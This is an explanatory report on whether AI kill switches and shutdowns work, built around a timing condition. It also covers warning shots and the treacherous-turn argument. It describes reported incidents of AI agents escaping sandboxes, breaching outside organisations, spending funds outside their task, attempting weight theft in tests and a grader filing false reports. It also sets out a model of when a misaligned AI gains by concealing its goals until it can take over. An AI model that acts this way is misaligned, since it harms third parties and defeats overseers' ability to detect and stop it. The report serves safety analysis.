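# Whether kill switches and data center shutdowns help when AI gives no warning or warnings are ignored

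## What shutting down an AI system involves, and why timing decides whether it works

An emergency shutdown stops an AI system quickly because its operator or a government has concluded that it is dangerous. The mechanism for doing this is usually called a kill switch, a term familiar from factory machines. The idea became central to AI policy in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recounts that two days after OpenAI disclosed this, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed a kill-switch requirement nearly two years earlier. In September he told a panel of experts to study the option, The Indian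 Express (2026) reported. OpenAI announced its own kill switch in November.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them. Timing is a separate concern. A shutdown helps only if someone learns of the danger in time, decides to act, and can reach every copy of the system that matters. If these conditions often fail, the ability to shut a system down adds some safety in borderline cases but little otherwise. Whether that is right depends partly on what there is to turn off.

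### What there is to turn off

A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day) is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets through training. The file does nothing until a computer loads it onto specialised chips, takes in some text and computes a response. This process is called inference, and the software that performs it is called an inference engine. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, with or without the developer's consent.

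A popular AI service runs copies of the same weights on many machines in data centers around the world, with backup systems meant to keep work going through an outage, as The Indian Express points out. Cutting power to one building therefore stops some copies while others keep running. The weights also remain on disk, so anyone with a copy could end the shutdown by starting the system again.

People usually interact with more than the bare model. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of an international conference on AI safety, uses "AI model" only for the program that turns inputs into outputs. It defines an "AI system" as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. An AI agent makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, creating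 files, acting on the web or handing work to other agents.

The model in an AI agent only produces output. A surrounding program reads that output and carries out any commands in it, such as opening a web page or running code. The program then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next output, and the loop repeats. Cutting off inference stops this loop, but a script that the agent has already started on someone else's server will keep running because it doesn't need the model's next output.

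### From one agent to the whole world

"Shutting down an AI" can mean anything from ending one agent's session to shutting down every large data center on Earth. The engineering is most advanced for the smallest shutdowns. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks research jobs and can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. If the job involves an agent, the researcher must also link it to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The code attaches the identifier to each request for model output, and the inference engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before responding. When a person or an automated monitor orders a stop, Control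 Room marks the identifier as terminated and the engine rejects later requests from that job.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that the researcher's code keeps running after the stop and can keep requesting output, but receives none. OpenAI placed the check at the engine because research code is decentralised and changes constantly, which makes it a poor place for a safety mechanism. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a caching layer that lets the system handle a huge volume of permission checks, and OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every request, which engineers call failing closed.

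Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, while the public service has separate systems for taking models down. Control Room can stop only the inference that passes through it, which is presumably why OpenAI keeps checking for models running outside it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports these checks. The performance figures come from OpenAI itself. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results and has not disclosed how often it has used the system to end a job.

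Withdrawing a whole model is a bigger step. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Claude Mythos and Claude Fable for all foreign nationals. The government was worried that people could turn the models into weapons, rather than that the models would go rogue. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* reports that Anthropic could not tell American users from others, so it disabled access for everyone. The episode shows that a developer can take a hosted model away from all its users, and that a shutdown can affect many more people than intended when the developer can't limit it to specific users.

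The next level up is shutting down everything one company runs. OpenAI did part of this in July, immediately after the Hugging Face attack. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier-model inference in its research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. Stopping a company's public service as well would affect far more than the company itself. Gary Barlet, public sector CTO at the security firm Illumio, told ITPro in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that businesses that have built a model into their operations could see those operations disrupted overnight.

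Shutting down a data center stops every model in it, along with everything else its customers are running there, but the dangerous model may keep working elsewhere. Nearly all AI systems now run in third-party data centers, and Mondaq concludes that disconnecting users from a center, or closing it entirely, would be effective against them. Systems on a customer's own premises are harder to shut down, because the developer would need remote access to the device and the owner may have tampered with it to block the command.

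To turn off all the large data centers in a country, a government must first know where they are and which chips they hold. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded the tools for this task by how ready the technology is. They saw no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, inspecting data centers, or restricting chips at the data center level, for example with kill switches. They gave their lowest grade, for technology that has no working prototype or is still undefined in important ways, to chips that verify and report their own location and to controls on consumer computers. The grades are preliminary estimates of technological readiness, so a high grade does not mean that any government has the system in place. A worldwide shutdown would need many governments to act together,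 or else much cruder methods.

A wider shutdown stops more copies of the system, but it also disrupts more people who have done nothing wrong and takes longer to authorise. An engineer on call can end one job on a suspicion, but nobody will close a country's data centers without better evidence. Gathering that evidence takes time, which makes the shutdown less likely to work.

### Switch, protocol and pause

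Writers on the subject often use "kill switch" for things that have little in common. In the strict sense, a kill switch is a technical means, prepared in advance, of stopping an AI system quickly. Control Room is one example. A kill switch can combine several mechanisms. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, lists several layers at which an operator could intervene: blocking users, revoking access to networks, stopping communication between servers, and reducing or freezing computing power.

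A kill switch needs a shutdown protocol, an agreed procedure that sets what triggers a shutdown, who decides, what they turn off and in what order, and when it may restart. OpenAI published part of one in August 2026. Its monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Without it, a company could spend the whole emergency debating whether to act, however well engineered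 its switch is.

A pause, unlike an emergency shutdown, is a planned stop to training or release that a developer decides on when no emergency is in progress. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it hardened its research environments. In September it paused the training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, as The Insider reports. It has also held back the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because there was not enough time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The two training pauses are less clear examples because they followed incidents, but their purpose was to allow time for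 repairs. A developer can take days to agree on a pause, but an emergency shutdown may require a faster decision.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a conditional promise to pause that Sloan (2024) described in Fortune as a kill switch, in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*. The companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, as quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is voluntary, lets each company set its own thresholds with input from governments and others, and contains nothing about how to turn off a system that is already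 running. Sloan also noted that the agreement had no legal weight and did not define the thresholds.

### The timing condition

Suppose that an AI system has begun to do something that will end in catastrophe unless someone stops it. Call the moment after which turning the system off no longer prevents the catastrophe the point of no return. A shutdown then succeeds only if

detection time + decision time + execution time < time from the first dangerous act to the point of no return.

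Response time is the sum of detection time, decision time and execution time. Detection time runs from the first dangerous act until a person or an automated monitor identifies it as dangerous. Decision time runs from then until the order to shut down. Execution time runs from the order until the last copy that matters has stopped.

In a hypothetical case, an agent begins copying itself to outside servers. The company's staff notice after 6 hours, its executives and lawyers take 12 hours to agree on a shutdown, and the shutdown itself takes 1 hour. The response time is 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 hours. If the point of no return comes 24 hours after the first copy, the shutdown succeeds with 5 hours to spare. If it comes after 10 hours, while the executives and lawyers are still deliberating, the same response is 9 hours too late.

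In the 10-hour case, a better switch would not have helped, because the response takes 18 hours even if the shutdown itself is instantaneous. Also halving the decision time reduces the total to 12 hours, which is still too slow. The company has to detect the problem sooner as well. If it does so in 3 hours, decides in 6 and has an instant switch, it finishes in 9 hours, with one hour to spare.

OpenAI's published figures fit the same pattern. If the alert and the responding teams each take the full 30 minutes that the company allows, and Control Room then takes its full 35 seconds, the total is just over an hour, and the switch accounts for about one per cent of it. That hour begins only when the monitoring system surfaces the activity. If the monitors missed a model's dangerous behaviour for two days, those two days would count as detection time too. Detection can be fast. In the September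 incident, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But this is OpenAI's own account of one incident, in an environment it was already watching closely.

How long people have before a shutdown would be too late is harder to estimate than how long the shutdown takes, and it depends on the type of shutdown. Barnett and colleagues contrast a rogue AI that has spread to a few data centers, which the authorities can easily locate and shut off, with one that runs as many copies on consumer hardware or a network of hijacked computers, which may be impossible to track down. Once a copy has left the company's machines, it may be too late for the company's own switch to work but not for a nationwide shutdown. The wider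 shutdown can work for longer after an AI starts to spread, but it also takes longer to carry out because more people have to agree and there is more to turn off, so whether it is worth choosing depends on the case.

### The argument under test

With these terms in place, the case against relying on emergency shutdown runs as follows.

1. There may be no warning. The system may do nothing that people could recognise as dangerous until the point of no return has passed.
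2. If there is a warning, people may find it too late, or they may see it and fail to act.
3. If people do order a shutdown in time, it may not reach every copy that matters.
4. So shutdown measures help only in borderline cases.

The first three statements each describe a way the timing condition can fail. Without a warning, detection alone uses up the available time. Finding a warning late delays detection, and ignoring one delays the decision. If nobody can reach a copy of the system, execution never finishes.

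A case is borderline if having a prepared switch determines whether the shutdown happens in time. If the invented company had no such switch and needed 10 hours to carry out the shutdown instead of 1, its response time would be 28 hours instead of 19. The switch would therefore make a difference only if the point of no return fell between 19 and 28 hours, as it does in the 24-hour case. If that point came earlier, the company would fail even with the switch, and if it came later, the company would succeed without it.

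The width of the band depends on what the company has prepared. If it also agrees beforehand on who decides and on what evidence, the decision takes 2 hours instead of 12. The response time then drops to 9 hours, the band stretches from 9 to 28 hours, and the 10-hour emergency, which had looked hopeless, falls inside it. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, by arguing that good preparation makes the band wide.

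The argument also has a logical gap. Its premises are about what may happen, but the conclusion that shutdown measures help only at the margin requires at least one of the failures to occur in most of the emergencies that matter. Warnings might not always come, for example, but they could still come nine times in ten. The argument therefore needs evidence about how often, and under what conditions, each failure occurs.

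The argument about timing is also narrower than much of the scepticism in the press. The Indian Express writes that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, though it cites no survey. Among its reasons are that hackers could seize control of a switch and that abruptly turning off AI systems could disrupt power grids and financial systems. These are reasons to hesitate before building or using a switch. The timing argument is about whether anyone would use a switch soon enough, assuming that one exists and that using it would be worth the disruption.

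This report concerns emergencies, such as Barnett and colleagues' examples of a data center running a rogue autonomous AI and an AI that a malicious actor is using for a large-scale cyberattack. The gravest kind of emergency is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. An off switch is useful in everyday cases whether or not it helps in a catastrophe. For example, an agent that has started deleting the wrong files is worth stopping within 35 seconds.

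## What a warning shot is, and whether there would be one

The argument's first premise is that a dangerous AI may do nothing recognisably dangerous until it is too late to stop it. AI safety writers have debated this for more than a decade, usually by asking whether there will be "warning shots". A soldier who fires a warning shot misses on purpose, to make an approaching driver stop. In AI safety, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows the danger and could prompt people to act.

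A warning shot can help with an emergency shutdown in two ways. If the dangerous system shows signs of danger early, its operators have more time to stop it. If an older, weaker system misbehaved months before, the company may have responded by installing better monitors or deciding who can order a shutdown. Either would shorten its response time, though the earlier misbehavior doesn't reveal what the newer system is doing. The premise is about signs from the dangerous system itself, but most of the evidence against the premise comes from weaker systems.

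### What counts as a warning shot

An AI is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Under the loosest definition in use, a warning shot is any public display of misalignment short of an existential catastrophe. Even a chatbot that threatens its users could qualify.

Other definitions depend on how people react. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant people substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. He later said he meant events that change the minds of more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive. A stricter definition, of a "convincing" warning shot, requires more than half of policy-makers to want AI development to stop.

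These standards are very hard to meet. A commenter replied to Kokotajlo that COVID-19 would probably fail his test as a warning about pandemics, and that perhaps no event would pass it for any existential risk. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise that estimate only to 0.25 per cent after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or caused over $10 billion in damage. Kokotajlo conceded that events which convince a tenth of sceptics also deserve attention, and that a run of minor incidents could have the same effect as one big one.

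In the discussion under his post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger counts an event as a warning shot for a given problem, such as deception, if a model in real use causes obvious harm because of that problem. Finding deception in a laboratory test would not qualify.

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that the notion is circular, because a warning shot is a conclusion people draw rather than something they observe. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot has promised only to become convinced once something convinces them. A warning shot also, by definition, does no great harm. If soldiers at a checkpoint fire at a car and kill the people inside, nobody calls that a warning shot. So anyone who prefers to can call an AI warning shot a minor bug that the company has already fixed.

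Gwern's objection weakens definitions that depend on how people react. It does less damage to definitions that depend on what happened, although someone still has to judge whether the behaviour reveals a real danger. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by separating whether an event will occur from whether it will lead to effective action. The question here is only whether it will occur.

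A company can also reduce disagreement by deciding beforehand what it would treat as a sign of danger. For example, it could choose a model copying its weights to a server that appears to be outside the company's control but isn't. Staff can check whether this has happened even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is in general. But people can ask for too much evidence. One researcher, asked what would change their mind, said an AI would have to take control of a data center. Shutting the AI down might no longer work by then.

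### Sydney and Three Mile Island

Whether a real event counts as a warning shot can depend on the definition. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine, and users soon brought out a persona called Sydney that threatened some of them. Gwern recalls that it threatened to kill people or report them to the police, and that most people found this funny because it could do neither. The Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin treated the behaviour as a bug to patch. Fans set Sydney's lines to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Similar personas appeared in later models from other companies, and Gwern thinks those models had probably learned them from online accounts of Sydney.

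Sydney was a warning shot on the loosest definition, since its behaviour was public and Microsoft had not intended it. It clearly did not change the minds of half of all sceptics, let alone turn half of policy-makers against AI development. It is unclear whether Sydney meets Hubinger's definition, because the model was in public use but did little harm. Sydney shows that a sign of misalignment can be visible to millions of people without giving anyone a reason to turn the system off.

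The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, is a better candidate. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The containment building held, so little radiation reached the public. The damage was obvious and widely known, but far less serious than a full release of the core would have been. The accident led the US government to overhaul operator training and the oversight of plants, though not to abandon nuclear power. It would therefore fail the nuclear equivalent of the policy-maker test. This suggests that the test is too strict, because an event can be a useful warning if it leads people to run a dangerous technology more carefully.

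Three Mile Island also had a predecessor. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. The operators made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they closed off the leak in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged it to warn other plants, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Davis-Besse was a near miss, an event in which luck or a late correction prevented serious harm. The engineer took it as a warning and most other people did not, as one would expect from Gwern's argument. An event can also be a warning shot on the loosest definition without being a near miss. Sydney, for example, was never close to hurting people on a large scale.

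Investigators could trace the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to a particular valve and to particular decisions in the control room. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that AI companies are much worse placed to learn from their failures. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky cooling line, and they changed the design. When an AI misbehaves, they write, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. If they are right, the developer can learn from one model's warning that something is wrong, but not how to recognise the same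 fault in the next model.

### Test results and fire alarms

A worrying test result differs from a warning shot because researchers set up the situation to see what the AI would do. Anthropic, for example, reported that its model Claude sometimes tried to steal its own weights when an artificial test gave it an easy opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares list similar results and explain that they rarely alarm anyone because the AI misbehaves in only a small fraction of runs, the scenario is contrived, and the AI may only have been playing a role. These are sensible reasons for caution about any single result. For a shutdown, though, a test has a big advantage over an event in the outside world because the system is still on the company's machines when the researchers find the problem.

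Yudkowsky's idea of a "fire alarm" differs from a warning shot because it concerns signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at intellectual work in general, is close. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* introduced his essay on the idea, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He took the image from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out questionnaires while the room slowly filled with smoke. A student alone responded 75 per cent of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, and a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time.

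Yudkowsky's explanation is that people in a group are afraid of looking foolish, so each waits for the others. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody loses face by leaving. He argued that there will never be such an alarm for AI, because every sign will be open to dispute.

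*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, from the website AISafety.info, distinguishes fire alarms from warning shots. A fire alarm would be a sign of high capability and need not involve damage or misbehaviour. For example, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if everyone had agreed beforehand that general reasoning would soon follow. People once suggested chess, Go, art and driving as such milestones, but AI passed them without general agreement that AGI was near. The page also reports a dissent by the researcher Katja Grace, who notes that people often ignore literal fire alarms and doubts that their main function is to create common knowledge. She accepts that fear of embarrassment can paralyse a group but thinks there are many ways to deal with it.

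Under the timing condition, the lack of a fire alarm mainly affects decision time. The people in the smoke experiment could all see the smoke. OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt is one way to address this, because it lets an engineer act on weak evidence without persuading everyone first. The rule does nothing if a system gives no warning signs, and some writers think the most dangerous systems would give none.

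### Why there might be no warning

The case for expecting no warning has three steps.

1. An AI with harmful goals does better by hiding them until it is strong enough to succeed.
2. There is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could frighten people but could not yet defeat them.
3. So any disaster that people see and survive will come from a weaker AI, and the AI that can end in catastrophe will not reveal itself in time.

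The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the behaviour in step 1 the treacherous turn. In his account, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once nobody can stop it. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains that the idea answers an obvious criticism of the book's larger argument. The criticism is that developers would test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that a sufficiently intelligent AI with harmful goals would behave well in the test in order to be released. Experience could also mislead developers. If each generation of AI had been smarter and safer than the one before, they would reasonably expect the next to be safer too, even if it was the first one smart enough to pretend.

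*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains why an AI's incentives change as it becomes more capable. A weak AI gains more by trading and cooperating with people than by fighting them, and it has reason to seem friendly because its operators can shut it down or change its goals. Past a certain level of ability, it can take what it wants and resist being switched off. Its goals stay the same throughout, so its earlier behavior would not have revealed them.

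A simple model shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose an AI will get only one attempt, because its developers will shut it down if it fails, and that it cares only about eventually succeeding. Let *p* be its chance of success if it acts now, *P* its chance if it waits until it is stronger, and *q* the chance that it still exists with the same goals by then. It does better by waiting if

*q* × *P* > *p*.

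If the AI has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding now, a 60 per cent chance later, and an even chance of surviving until then, waiting gives it a 30 per cent chance overall, thirty times better than acting now. Acting now would be the better choice only if the AI thought its chance of surviving was below about 1.7 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why an AI that reasons this way could be patient even if it expected its developers to replace it quite often.

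Step 2 comes from Kokotajlo. He considered an AI about as smart as a very smart politician, which escapes and takes over North Korea but is stopped by people before it goes further. This would certainly be a warning shot, but he thought it unlikely because there is "a very narrow range of AI capability" between a system too stupid to do frightening damage and one too smart to fail at a takeover. An AI inside that range would probably realise it and wait. The exception he found most plausible was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which would gamble on a 1 per cent chance of success and get part of the way before failing. He put the probability of something like this at about 5 per cent.

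Another participant in the same discussion suggested that an AI could be dangerous and still fail to understand something basic, such as the fact that it runs on a physical machine. It might then make no backup before its takeover attempt cut the power to its own data center. He thought something like this had a 2 to 10 per cent chance of happening and serving as a warning. All of these numbers are personal guesses from 2020, so they are weak evidence of how likely a warning is.

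Kokotajlo's narrow range is measured in ability, but a shutdown takes time. AI that improved slowly enough could take years to cross even a narrow range, giving people many chances to notice something, while AI that improved very quickly could cross a wide one in a week. The claim therefore supports the case that there would be no warning only if it is combined with a view about how fast AI will improve, or with the claim that systems inside the range will hide.

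Yudkowsky and Soares defend step 3. They find it hard to predict whether there will be warning shots, and answer "maybe". But they are confident that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not give one, because it would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last second. A disaster that serves as a warning would almost have to come from a much dumber AI. They also reject the idea that damage grows in proportion to ability, so that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would destroy a tenth of the planet. They point out that primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon.

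This argument is convincing for an AI that is already superintelligent, but less so for AIs that fall short of that. An AI with excellent skills in one area, such as hacking, might do irreversible harm while making obvious mistakes in others. The definition of a point of no return doesn't require the AI that reaches it to be nearly infallible. Critics of the no-warning argument dispute whether such an AI would also hide well.

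### Why a dangerous AI might give itself away

A critic of Hubinger's post asked why AI should be different from humans, who are intelligent and constantly deceive each other, but often get caught. If the argument that a deceptive AI would wait were sound, it should also show that no human would deceive another until he could take over the world, which is plainly false. The critic expected an AI to do something like trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. People would eventually discover the trick, and that would be a warning shot well before any takeover attempt.

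The reply he received compared the AI to sailors planning a mutiny, who say nothing until enough of the crew has joined them. The captain may have no warning even though the crew's anger has grown gradually. Both comparisons have some force, because they are about different acts. An embezzler profits from the money itself, and an AI with modest or short-term aims is in a similar position. It can get what it wants before anyone notices, and it may not care what happens to it afterwards. A mutineer gains nothing unless the whole plan succeeds, and the same is true of an AI whose aims require it to escape human control. For that AI, a small fraud isn't worth the risk, because discovery could mean shutdown.

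A commenter on Kokotajlo's post also expected plenty of visible misconduct, with AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting. He gave only a 10 to 20 per cent chance that every AI would want to take over and the only frightening event would be a failed attempt. He thought it much more likely that developers would gradually eliminate the other failures and be left with the patient, treacherous ones. On this view, many early warnings would be followed by a quiet period that developers could easily mistake for success.

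Frequent retraining is another reason to expect early attempts. Developers replace their AIs every few months, and an AI that expects retraining to change its goals can't count on a better opportunity later. In the model above, suppose that the AI must go through five rounds of retraining before it is strong enough, and that its goals have a 40 per cent chance of surviving each round. The goals then have about a 1 per cent chance of surviving all five, and waiting gives the AI a 0.6 per cent chance of success. Acting now gives it a better chance, 1 per cent, but the attempt will almost certainly fail where people can see it.

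Hubinger doubts that retraining would put much pressure on a deceptive model. He expects developers to build new models from old ones or by similar methods, so the replacement would probably have similar goals and the old model would lose little by being replaced. If the goals had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, they would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five, and waiting would again be far better. A model might also try to pass on its goals by influencing how its developers train the next one. Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, and the answer could vary between developers.

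AI abilities are also uneven. A model can be superb at programming but poor at judging what people will notice, so it might overrate its abilities or overlook an obvious obstacle and give itself away. A successful takeover without warning requires an AI to be good at taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether it is ready. Whether unevenness produces a warning depends on which of these abilities develops first. An AI that develops deception and judgement early will hold back until it can win, but there will be botched attempts if the ability to do damage comes before good judgement.

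A further reason to expect failed attempts is that the AIs that act will tend to be the overconfident ones, even if most AIs judge their chances fairly well. Suppose ten AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and each will act only if it believes its chance is at least 50 per cent. Any AI that acts has greatly overestimated its chance, and it will fail nine times out of ten. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

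One answer to this is that developers' controls would stop the clumsy attempts, so the first such attempt to get through might come from an AI capable enough to succeed. That is a good reason to doubt that the public would see a warning, but the developer might still see one, since its staff can find blocked attempts in the logs. A warning that only the developer sees may be enough for an emergency shutdown.

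According to all of these replies, the absence of warning depends on the AI having aims that reward patience, expecting those aims to survive retraining, concealing them well and judging its own strength accurately. If any of these conditions fails, there is a fair chance of a warning sign. The conditions are not independent, since an AI that is better at planning would probably also be better at concealment and self-assessment. Multiplying four separate probabilities would therefore probably make a silent AI seem less likely than it is.

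### Whether silence requires a sudden jump

The discussion under Hubinger's post was mainly about whether a lack of warnings would require a sudden jump in ability. Hubinger had argued that training an advanced AI would cost so much more than running one that most organisations would use copies of the same system, or build near-copies of it. If that system were secretly misaligned, its copies could coordinate and all act against people at once, irreversibly. No copy would then defect early and serve as a warning.

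His critic replied that this assumed the AIs, as a group, would jump straight from barely managing any deception to carrying out a coordinated treacherous turn. If their abilities grew gradually, they should at some stage try to deceive people and do it badly. The critic also listed other ways people might discover the problem, such as a researcher demonstrating it convincingly, and thought that having many similar AIs would do little to prevent most of these discoveries.

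A third participant defended Hubinger's conclusion without assuming the jump. He argued that if AIs become good at deception and self-assessment before they become good at taking over, the first takeover attempt will succeed even if each ability improves smoothly, because no AI will try until it is ready. His mutiny example supports this, since a crew's resentment can build steadily while the captain sees no evidence of it.

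It emerged that they had been using "warning shot" for different things. The defender had at first been thinking of events in which someone dies or millions of dollars disappear. The critic was willing to count a well-known experiment with a boat-racing game, in which the AI learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the race. The critic then gave his own probabilities for different kinds of warning, on the assumptions that there was no sudden jump and that nobody had solved the underlying problem by the time AIs were capable of each kind of harm:

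| Kind of warning | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to reputation | An assistant pretends it can't use a scheduling tool | 95% |
| Harm comparable to a crime | An AI running a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI secretly plans and carries out the bombing of an enemy building | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and people stop it | 20% |

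He agreed that an AI might succeed in taking over the world before any had tried and failed, but he didn't think this mattered much for predicting the future. Hubinger still expected no warning shot for deception, by which he meant a deployed model doing real harm while trying to avoid detection. The defender expected minor warnings but thought they would make institutions only moderately more careful.

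The defender seems right that, logically, there could be no warning of a takeover even if progress is gradual, but the critic seems right that it would then be surprising to see no warning of anything else. Neither point settles how useful a kill switch would be. The scheduling tool and the embezzled money would give a company reason to prepare, but the most important emergency is in the bottom row, where even the critic thought a failed attempt unlikely.

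Sudden jumps still matter for timing. One reason to worry about them, according to the post *takes on takeoff*, is that there may be "less/negative time between a warning shot and the End". Negative time would mean that the catastrophe came first. With a jump, even an obvious warning could leave people too little time to respond, so the timing condition could fail without any deception by the AI.

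### What the incidents of 2026 settle

The Hugging Face attack and the other unauthorized actions of 2026 support one part of the critic's case, the prediction that weaker systems would misbehave visibly. Some of them affected outside organisations, and people found out while they could still turn the systems off. These incidents contradict the expectation that AI would look entirely harmless until a catastrophe.

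The incidents are much weaker evidence about stronger systems. Suppose one person believes that highly capable AIs will keep getting caught, and another believes that they will learn to hide what they do. Both would expect an AI of middling ability to misbehave and get caught, so seeing it happen gives neither much reason to change their mind. The public record also contains only the incidents that someone detected. If a system has hidden its actions successfully, it is missing from the record, which then makes AI look easier to catch than it is.

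Better evidence would come from an AI that could hide what it was doing and had a reason to, but still left signs that its developers found. A developer could look for such evidence by giving a capable model an apparent chance to misbehave unseen while secretly running a second set of monitors. If the second set regularly caught misbehavior that the ordinary monitors missed, the developer would learn that the model was hiding things and could still be caught. If the second set caught nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might have had no harmful aims or might have suspected it was being tested.

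## Warnings that were found too late

An AI system can leave clear evidence of what it is doing and still run for weeks before anyone who could stop it looks at that evidence. This is the late detection in the argument's second premise. Better monitoring can shorten the delay when the evidence is already in a log, though it can't help with an AI that leaves no evidence.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a test on 26 June 2026 in which an OpenAI model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and made a payment from it to finish a task. In its chain of thought, the reasoning that such models write out before they act, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September, although the evidence had been in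 its records, in plain English, since June.

### How long the companies took

The table below compares six cases from 2026. The dates of the Hugging Face attack and the events before it come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the dates of OpenAI's other cases come from Forlini. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives the dates for Anthropic, whose models broke into real organisations during misconfigured tests. Where a company has given only a month, the table shows the range of possible delays.

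| Incident | First act | Company found out | Public learned | Days to discovery | Days to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breach three organisations | from April | by 30 July | 30 July | 120 at most | 91–120 for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | 26 May | about 26 May (one team) | by 26 August | about 0 | 92 at most |
| OpenAI model spends from a wallet outside its task | 26 June | September | mid-October | 67–96 | about 110 |
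| Two other OpenAI incidents | June | August or September | mid-October | 32–121 | more than 100 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 | 10 |
| OpenAI's automated grader tries to file false reports | 6 October | by 16 October | by 16 October | 10 at most | 10 at most |

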